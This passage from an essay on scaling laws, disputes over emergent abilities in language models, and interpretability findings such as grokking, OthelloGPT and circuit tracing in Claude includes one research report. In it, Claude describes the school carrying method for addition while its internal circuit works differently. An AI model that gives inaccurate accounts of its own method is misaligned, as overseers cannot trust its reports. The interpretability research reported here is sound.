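
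The MOS 6502 chip that Jonas and Kording studied has 3,510 transistors, not many more than the largest hydra has neurons. With a short program in its memory, the chip can do long division. A neuron is far more complicated than a transistor, so a lack of neurons is probably not why a hydra can't do arithmetic. Its neurons aren't connected in a way that does arithmetic, and nothing in a hydra's life would favour such connections.

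A low neuron count can help rule out an ability. No known animal with a few thousand neurons does anything like mathematics, so we can safely assume that an animal with 1,000 neurons doesn't either. A high count is much less useful for predicting that an animal has an ability. An elephant has 257 billion neurons but can't learn algebra. To predict better, we would need to know where in the brain the neurons are, what kinds they are and what they connect to. To predict whether an animal can do long division, we would also need to know whether anyone had taught it.

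## Whether abilities appear suddenly as networks grow

Neuron counts are a poor guide to what an animal can do. For neural networks, researchers have formulas that accurately predict one measure of performance from the number of parameters. If the formulas also predicted what a model can do, "a network with 175 billion parameters" would be a far more informative description than "it multiplies matrices". Much of the dispute is about whether abilities improve steadily with size or appear suddenly. The hydra comparison works either way, since it requires only that small and large networks differ.

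### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of computation. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that the loss of their language models closely followed a power law:

L(N) = (c/N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Kaplan's group found an α of about 0.076. With that value, using ten times as many parameters multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, which is a 16% drop. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which has nearly 120 times as many parameters, should cut the loss by about 30%, as long as the larger model also gets enough data and training.

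In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that also includes D, the number of tokens in the training data:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset were, because text can't be predicted perfectly. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for it. DeepMind's later model Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula predicts a slightly lower loss of 1.94. Chinchilla did perform better than Gopher in DeepMind's tests.

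Neither formula includes a term for arithmetic, translation or any other ability. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and any one ability affects only a few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives those tokens rises from 0.1 to almost 1. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.3, but its average loss falls by only 0.00023, so a model could learn to add without anyone noticing the change in its average loss.

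### A jump in arithmetic

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases in which performance seemed to jump in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They also gave the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On a graph, performance stays near the level of guessing as models grow, then rises well above it.

One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores for GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over a wide range of sizes, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, *Large Language Models and Emergence* reports scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

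The rise in these numbers may be less sudden than it looks on a graph. The 175-billion-parameter model is about 13 times as large as the next largest, and OpenAI reported no results for sizes in between, so nobody can tell from this family of models whether the score jumped at some point or rose steadily between the two sizes.

A test called Word in Context better illustrates how badly people can misjudge the effect of making a model larger. A model reads two sentences that share a word and has to say whether the word has the same meaning in both. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example to follow. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the cause might be its design or its training objective, because it reads text in only one direction. However, PaLM, a Google model of the same general design, did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, but not at 62 billion.

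Wei and colleagues also counted techniques as emergent if they helped only large models. For example, asking models to write out their reasoning before answering improved their results on mathematical word problems only if they had roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" says that the size at which an ability appears isn't a fixed property of the ability, and that better training data might produce it in a smaller model. It also reports that on six tasks, loss on the correct answers improved with size among small models while their scores stayed flat. That observation became the basis of the main objection to the paper.

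### Ten tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that a correct answer is k tokens long and that a model gets each token right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the probability of a completely correct answer is

P(all correct) = p^k

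The table shows what happens for an answer of ten tokens as a model improves.

| Probability of getting each token right | Probability that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

If an answer is marked right only when every token is right, the score stays near zero while per-token accuracy, p, rises from zero to 0.5. The score rises from 11% to 90% as p goes from 0.8 to 0.99. The number of wrong tokens in the same answers falls steadily throughout.

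The number of test questions matters too. A model with p = 0.5 gets about one answer in a thousand completely right. On a test with 100 questions, it has a 91% chance of getting none right, so a researcher may conclude that it can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't actually independent. For example, a model that fails to carry a one may get several digits wrong together. Their calculation shows that a smooth improvement could produce an apparent jump, but they needed experiments to find out whether it does.

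They tested four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required the whole answer to be right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the small models got more problems completely right than they would by guessing.

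Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many of the reported jumps. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the correct option highest. The 92% figure would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two methods anyway. They ran a more direct test on Google's LaMDA models, using tasks where the models had seemed to improve suddenly. The jump disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth and so improves as the model becomes less wrong.

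Finally, they produced jumps on purpose, using small networks that compress and rebuild photographs. The average error of these networks falls smoothly as the networks grow. They then scored the networks by how many photographs had an error below a chosen cutoff. By this measure, the networks suddenly gained the ability to rebuild images as they grew.

An early version of their paper said that the researcher's choice of metric creates emergent abilities. The published version says only that the choice can explain them, and that language models may still have real emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". This doesn't follow from the result about metrics. No single parameter can add two numbers, so a network that can add has an ability that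 its parts lack, even if that ability improves smoothly as networks grow. A smooth curve is evidence against abilities appearing suddenly, but it has no bearing on the philosophical senses of emergence.

### When only the whole answer counts

For many purposes, only the all-or-nothing score matters. A program with one wrong character may not run, for example. In their survey of the dispute, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object to token edit distance because one wrong digit can make an answer wrong by thousands. If the correct total is 9,204 and the model writes 2,204, the edit distance is only 1, but the answer is off by 7,000.

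Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. They recommend continuous measures for forecasting, which is reasonable, but a forecast of per-token accuracy may still be of little help to somebody who needs complete answers. A small error in that forecast can become a large error in the predicted share of complete answers that are right. Suppose two small models get each token right with probability 0.8 and 0.9, and a developer expects 0.95 from the next one. The developer should then expect it to get about 60% of ten-token answers completely right. If its true per-token accuracy is 0.99, it will get about 90% right.

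The metric objection also explains some cases better than others. Wei and colleagues had already considered the effect of all-or-nothing scoring in 2022, and pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where small errors can't build up over a long answer. Using the Brier score removed the jump on some of these tasks, but later researchers found others where it didn't.

### Thresholds in loss instead of size

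Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, proposed comparing models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did equally well, whether they had reached it by being larger or by training for longer.

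On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. One of the four was MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to law. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the exam questions with continuous measures, including the probability the model assigned to the correct option. Scores still began to improve only once the loss fell below 2.2, so the metric objection doesn't explain the whole pattern. But the improvement below that threshold was gradual.

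The figure of 2.2 applies only to models with the same data, design and way of splitting text into tokens, because all of these affect the loss. The threshold in loss still needs explaining. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests are harder than the other eight.

Another possible explanation for the sudden rise in MMLU scores is the answer format. Doing well on the test requires some knowledge of history and law, but also answering with the letter of an option, and other researchers have found that learning to do this causes the rise. A small model may therefore have more knowledge than its score suggests. The ability that appears late would then be answering multiple-choice questions, which is much less interesting than knowledge of 57 subjects.

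### The same network trained twice

Almost every graph of abilities against size uses one trained model for each size, because large models are expensive to train. Training starts with random parameter values and usually presents the data in a random order. A number called a seed determines both, and two models of the same size with different seeds can turn out differently.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers with hundreds of random seeds. One task was addition, with numbers of up to 35 digits in training and 40 digits in the test. At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. The seed affected whether accuracy rose smoothly or jumped as the network got larger, and where it jumped.

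The chance of success rose gradually with size, but a gradual rise can look like a jump. Suppose the chance is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four sizes. The most common outcome is failure at the two smaller sizes and success at the two larger ones. A graph of the most common outcome therefore jumps between the second and third sizes, although the chance rose by the same amount at every step. Someone who trains one model at each size might see the jump in a different place. In 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4), the model of the second size would succeed and the model of the third size would fail.

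The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. This is evidence against the view that a better metric always makes jumps disappear. Each model had either learned a general method for adding or had not. But the results are also evidence against the idea that an ability appears at one particular size. Networks with a single layer never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were, but above that minimum some models succeeded at sizes well below the one where most did.

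To test real language models, Zhao and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the parameters in the last layers with random values and trained the models further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU questions, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. This substitute for training from scratch takes less compute, but it may not show how much luck matters in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

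*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at the same time, including word length and vocabulary, and takes this as a sign of real reorganisation inside the network. If so, sudden change isn't limited to large models. Some small networks also begin to generalise abruptly long after memorising their training examples, without any change in size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Berti and colleagues conclude that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all.

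### Emergence without a jump

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that both sides of this dispute are using the wrong test. They say a jump in a score is neither what scientists in other fields mean by emergence nor good evidence of it. Their standard example is a fluid such as water, whose flow a physicist can predict using a few large-scale quantities, such as pressure, without following any molecule. Flow is emergent because these quantities are enough to predict it, whether or not anything happens suddenly.

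By their definition, a system shows emergence when its parts become organised so that a new, shorter description can predict what the system will do without the underlying details. Putnam's geometrical description of the square peg meets this standard. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find a few variables inside the network that explain a particular ability and predict it without the individual parameters.

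Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and say that emergence typically involves at least some of them:

- Adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- A sudden change, like the freezing of water, produces such an organisation.
- The system compresses information and uses the compressed version.
- The system finds a set of basic elements from which it can build up everything else, like an alphabet.
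- What the system learned from one task also works on different ones.

They hold language models to a higher standard of evidence than fluids because the structure in the two comes from different sources. Water molecules are all alike and follow simple rules, so any complicated pattern in the flow must come from their interactions. They call this "knowledge-out" emergence, and use "knowledge-in" for systems such as brains, economies and language models, which take in structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually, using an enormous amount of human writing. If the model can then do arithmetic, the training may in effect have programmed it to, and nobody would call a program's intended behaviour emergent.

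They add that a program may do nothing useful until somebody writes its last missing part, and then work perfectly. Its performance jumps, but the program has no new organisation that a shorter description could capture. A jump in a language model's score might have a similar cause, so they want evidence from inside the network. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard in the most recent version of their survey, and say that researchers have yet to apply it to most of the 137 abilities Wei listed as emergent.

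This is a more useful meaning of "emergence" than "unexpected improvement", because it gives researchers something specific to look for. But it isn't much of a guide to what a model can do. A network with no short description might still find the bug in Piper's game, and the lack of one would be a problem only for people trying to understand the network.

### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A capability is success at a particular kind of task, and it is emergent if it comes with the right sort of internal organisation. Intelligence, in their sense, is the use of such simplified descriptions to solve a wide range of problems with little effort, often by analogy. They sum this up as "less is more", in contrast to "more is different", the phrase that describes emergence in physics. Physicists, for example,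 apply the idea of an inverse-square law to gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator has many capabilities but can't adapt one of its methods to a new kind of problem. A gifted mathematician can do a great deal with a few ideas, despite perhaps being bad at sums.

They conclude that language models show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence is unproven. As evidence, they cite the models' huge number of parameters, their energy use, and research by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that found very complicated mechanisms behind even simple answers.

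The weak point in this argument is that it makes efficiency part of the definition of intelligence. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it means that a system that solved every problem a mathematician can, only with far more computation, would not be intelligent. Few readers would guess this from the claim that language models lack emergent intelligence. As with Searle's Chinese room, the conclusion doesn't predict that the models will fail at any task.

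Part of the argument is testable. Krakauer and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys and people learned associations between symbols. With enough trial and error, both developed the same pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. But people could also develop it within minutes after somebody explained the task in words. They say that nobody has shown this kind of change in a language model. Chatbots do change what they do after a sentence of instruction, but it is an open question whether their activations reorganise in a comparable way.

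### Havlík's more favourable account

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík agrees that emergence isn't a matter of steep curves, but he thinks language models clearly have it. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he asks readers to imagine that engineers had only ever built very large models. Nobody would have seen a small model fail, so no ability would count as emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, even though the abilities and their causes would be the same. A definition that depends on comparing models therefore leaves out what happens inside each one.

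Havlík's own account starts from the individual artificial neuron, which adds up its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear rule, meaning one whose output isn't just proportional to its input. If the rule were linear, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, and the network could learn only very simple patterns. Nonlinearity also makes training extremely sensitive to its starting values. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing a single starting parameter by about one part in ten billion altered the trained network as much as starting again with completely new values. He concludes that nobody can work out a network's abilities from the behaviour of its neurons, and compares this to Bedau's weak emergence, in which the only way to find out what a system will do is to let it run.

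Havlík also replies to Sheng Lu and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that supposedly emergent abilities come from models' skill at using examples in the prompt, together with memory and knowledge of language. He says that the prompt is part of the network's activity. The numbers that reach the first layer aren't marked as examples or as the question, so he thinks it makes no sense to credit the prompt instead of the model. This is a fair point about where the ability lies, but it doesn't refute Lu's explanation, because learning from examples could still be the one skill behind many apparently separate abilities.

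Havlík and Krakauer's group use nearly opposite tests for emergence. Havlík considers an ability emergent if there is no short way to derive it from the parts, while Krakauer and colleagues consider it emergent if there is a short way to describe it without mentioning the parts. In the Game of Life, the R-pentomino fits Havlík's account, since people had to run it to find out what it would do. The glider fits Krakauer's, because "moving down and right" is enough to predict where it will be.

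Havlík's test is also much easier to pass. He argues that recognising cats is emergent because the ability belongs to the whole network and not to any one neuron. The same is true of everything a trained network does, including the invented history that GPT-2 wrote for Piper, so calling an ability emergent in this sense doesn't help distinguish a strong model from a weak one. At one point, he says that nobody could deduce a network's abilities from its neurons even in principle. This is a stronger claim than weak emergence, because one can deduce what a network will do by running it.

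### Is size still the driver?

Havlík thinks scale is essential but is only one of several causes, along with a network's design, data and training, and the prompt. The evidence for this was already strong in 2022. Wei and colleagues listed 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 and a LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters scored close to chance, while PaLM did better with 62 billion. They suggested better training data might be the reason. Instruction tuning had at first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another group soon made it work with 11 billion. In 2023, a version of Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on MMLU, although it was less than a tenth of the size and took less computation to train.

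Reinforcement learning and having models reason at length before answering have since become major sources of progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. OpenAI hasn't published either figure.

AI models have kept improving on Epoch's measurements since 2024, when, according to Havlík, many theorists thought progress had reached a plateau. Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its article *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen faster since April 2024 than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 167 for that newer OpenAI model. This is a rise of about 16 points a year, close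 to the rate since 2024.

Progress on a single test looks very different over part of the same period. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%, while people could solve all the environments. In September, the foundation reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

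The two measures are compatible, because an index based on many tests can rise steadily while individual tests jump at different times, much as a model's average loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is also less abrupt when the results in between are included, such as the 30% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored in July. Each environment takes many steps, so making each step modestly more reliable could raise the score a great deal, as in the ten-token example.

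Neither measure isolates the effect of size. The 0.5% and the 62.7% belong to models from different companies, which may differ in parameters, training data, reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning they do for each move. Developers also had six months to prepare for this kind of test. The software around the model affects the score too. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day and with the same number of parameters, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The models that set successive records on the index also differ in all these ways.

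To measure the effect of size alone, researchers would have to train models of different sizes with the same data and methods, and repeat each size with several seeds. Du and colleagues kept the data and methods the same for models of up to 6 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues repeated each size with several seeds, but with much smaller models. Doing both with the largest models would cost far more than any company has been willing to spend on the question. The experiment in which researchers bred guppies for larger brains still isolates the effect of size better than any test available for the leading language models.

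## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can study a neural network far more thoroughly than any brain. Anyone with a copy of a network has a complete low-level description of it, and can change any of its numbers and run it again. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from this description what computations the network carries out. Where it succeeds, researchers can describe the computations that "it multiplies matrices" leaves out.

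### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

In modular addition, the count starts again after a fixed number, as on a clock, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer to do modular addition with 113 in place of 12, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. There are 12,769 such sums. The researchers trained the network repeatedly on about 3,800 of them and tested it on the rest.

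The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the sums left out of training, so it had evidently memorised its training data. Its accuracy on the left-out sums hardly changed for thousands more passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The same network first memorised the training sums and later learned to add. Its number of parameters, training objective and perfect accuracy on the training sums were the same at both stages, so these facts can't be used to tell the stages apart, just as "a collection of cells" doesn't distinguish a human from a hydra.

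Nanda and colleagues worked out its method from the parameters. The network turns each number a into an angle on a circle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the angle as a sine and a cosine. It then adds the angles for a and b using formulas taught in school, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Going past a full turn leads back to the start of the circle, just as it does on a clock, so the network never has to work out a remainder. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score:

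score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over the network's five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For the correct answer, every cosine is 1. One frequency wouldn't be enough, because some wrong answers would score almost as well. The table compares the correct answer to 55 + 71 with a wrong one. It weights the frequencies equally, though the real network's weights differ slightly.

| Frequency | Score for 13 (correct) | Score for 21 (wrong) |
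|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

To check this account, the researchers removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five made the network's performance clearly worse. Removing everything except the five cut its loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly worsening its performance.

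They also retraced the training by measuring how well the network did with only these five frequencies and without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it relied on memorisation. The circuit then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, while the test scores stayed poor. The scores jumped only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded. Weight decay caused the fading. It is a part of training that constantly pulls all the parameters towards zero, and so favours solutions that need smaller ones.

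This bears on the dispute about sudden abilities because the network's loss on unfamiliar sums, a continuous measure, also fell suddenly. A smoother score would therefore not have revealed the gradual progress. The researchers had to know the finished circuit before they could see it forming, and they still could not predict when the jump would come.

Networks trained on the same task can learn different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers got different circuits by changing the training settings. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies a network uses to its random starting values. Even for a task this small, knowing that a network can do it isn't enough to determine how.

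### A board that nobody showed the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million lists of moves from random legal games. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The training data did not include the board, the rules, or which squares are next to each other.

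After training, the network's top-ranked next move in Othello was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising whole games can't explain this. Othello has four possible first moves, and a network trained only on games that began with three of them still made illegal moves just 0.02% of the time.

To test whether the Othello network kept track of the board, researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that uses the Othello network's activations to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probe misclassified roughly 26% when the Othello network had random parameters, so the probe's own computation doesn't explain the low error rate.

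A network might contain this information without using it. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe reported a different board, for example with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the network had ignored the change. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, which the network can't have memorised.

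Simpler probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, did badly at first, when they were trained to predict whether a disc was black or white. Other researchers later made them almost perfect by having them predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, which is how the network had stored the board. A search inside a network can fail just because the researchers are looking for the wrong variable.

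In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including larger ones such as versions of Mistral and LLaMA, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

But a later analysis found evidence of many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, so the network may not work out the board by one procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for single neurons that follow such rules. The network could be a collection of rules of thumb and also have a model of the board, if the rules keep the model up to date.

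### Good directions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found that excellent predictions can hide a poor model of the world. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always gave a legal next turn, and they found good routes between places that had not been paired in training.

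The researchers then used a stricter test. Two journeys that have reached the same junction and have the same destination should have the same possible continuations, but the models often treated them differently. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets at impossible angles. These flaws also made routes less reliable when there were detours. With a 1% chance of a forced detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from a model trained on the shortest journeys fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

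Models trained on random journeys handled detours much better. Likewise, an Othello network trained on random games passed the stricter tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Random games and journeys include strange situations that experts avoid, so predicting them requires a more complete map. The amount of data may also matter, since Li and colleagues had 20 million random games but only about 140,000 championship games.

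Vafa's group extended the criticism in 2025, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. The force law that fitted its answers looked nothing like Newton's and changed from one set of solar systems to another. In Othello, models trained further to reconstruct boards often got the discs wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. A model trained to predict the next token may keep only the distinctions that affect the next token. This result is compatible with Li's probe, because a network's activations can contain information that the network doesn't use when it learns a new task.

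### A rhyme chosen in advance

Large language models are harder to study, partly because each neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* describes how researchers at Anthropic have dealt with this by training a substitute that approximates part of the original model. The substitute uses units called features, which more often correspond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or the word "rabbit". The researchers trace which features influence which others, then change the corresponding activations in the original model to check whether the predicted effects occur.

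Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. In one case, they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the intermediate step and a shortcut at the same time.

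The study of rhyme by Lindsey's group is more directly relevant to next-token prediction. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose earlier words that led up to "habit". When they added features for a different word, such as "green", the model built a line around that word in 70% of cases across 25 randomly chosen poems. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The model may not plan in the others, or the method may miss the planning.

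Planning is consistent with the training objective, because a model that has settled on a rhyme can predict the words leading up to it more accurately. Planning also occurs outside text. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that a leading chess network represents the best future moves internally and depends on these representations in some positions.

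### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but they found no sign of this method in the circuit. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and learned to do addition through a separate process. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence about what it did, whether people cite it for or against the claim that the model reasons.

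The stored fact about 6 and 9 was surprisingly general. The same feature was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes are numbered from a base year of 1959, so volume 36 dates from 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing the feature with one for 9 and 9 made the model predict 1998. Nobody had asked the model to add, so it first had to recognise that the reference called for addition.

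In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found rules of thumb in several other language models. They identified a small share of neurons that the models relied on mainly for simple sums. Each neuron responded to a pattern, such as one of the numbers or the answer lying within a certain range, and raised the probability of every answer that fitted the pattern. Their combined effect usually favoured the right answer, though no single neuron determined it. Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum reduced the model's accuracy on it more than switching off other neurons.

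"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the language models it studied do arithmetic with many overlapping rules of thumb, rather than by following a general algorithm or recalling memorised sums. This is good evidence that correct arithmetic need not come from the method taught in school. It also helps explain errors, because the rules can leave gaps where too few apply. But knowing that a model uses rules of thumb doesn't tell us how reliable they are. Some researchers have also found language models storing numbers along a helix, which allows a method closer to the rotations in the small network, so rules of thumb may not be the whole explanation even for addition.

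### Where a line of text should end

Emails, legal rulings and computer code often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the study that Alexander cites, explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The task is purely next-token prediction, so studying how the model does it can help show what that phrase leaves out.

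In the main example, a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42. The likely next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. A person can see this at a glance, but the model receives tokens, not characters.

The model stores the character count of the current line as a position on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. This keeps neighbouring counts distinct, whereas a single activation that grew along the line would make 41 hard to tell from 42 unless its values became very large. Another curve stores the width of earlier lines. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, rotates one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is therefore strongest when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets,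 and their combined output gives the number of characters left. Near the end of the computation, the model compares this number with the length of the likely next word.

Replacing the stored count with a different one changed where the model broke the line, as this account predicts. The researchers also used the mechanism to find an unusual failure. Some of the heads involved in counting respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, and inserting it into ordinary prose disrupted the line breaks. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones mostly came from code.

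This comes close to the evidence of emergence that Krakauer and colleagues asked for, in which a few variables inside a network predict a particular ability. The variables are the number of characters in the line so far, the line width, the space left and the length of the next word. But Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

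*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* looked for similar curves in three smaller models with openly available parameters, and found them when the model could work out the quantity from the token itself. When a model had to combine information from different places or extract it from the meaning of the text, the representations were more complicated or had no coherent shape.

### Words that the model has not written

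People can describe and reason about some, but not most, of what their brains are doing. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, they can do this with information that the brain broadcasts to many specialised processes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic reported a partial counterpart to this workspace in Claude.

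Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a given set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, either now or later. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

over 1,000 texts and over all later positions in each. J is a table of numbers that gives the typical effect of a small change at that layer. Multiplying a set of activations by J and converting the result into tokens produces a ranked list of words.

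In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the lists from its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which were not in the prompt either. When the researchers suppressed the activations that the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

The lens picks out activations connected with words, so the model's ability to put them into words is unsurprising. The result about reasoning is more informative, because the method didn't guarantee it. The researchers also list differences from the brain. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back to earlier stages, while information only moves forward through the layers within one pass through Claude.

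The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example with an open model, says that the findings don't settle the question. Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic studying its own models, though it invited outside comment, including from two neuroscientists who helped develop a version of the theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that the study was still changing in early June, partly in response to their questions.

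### The same picture from two networks

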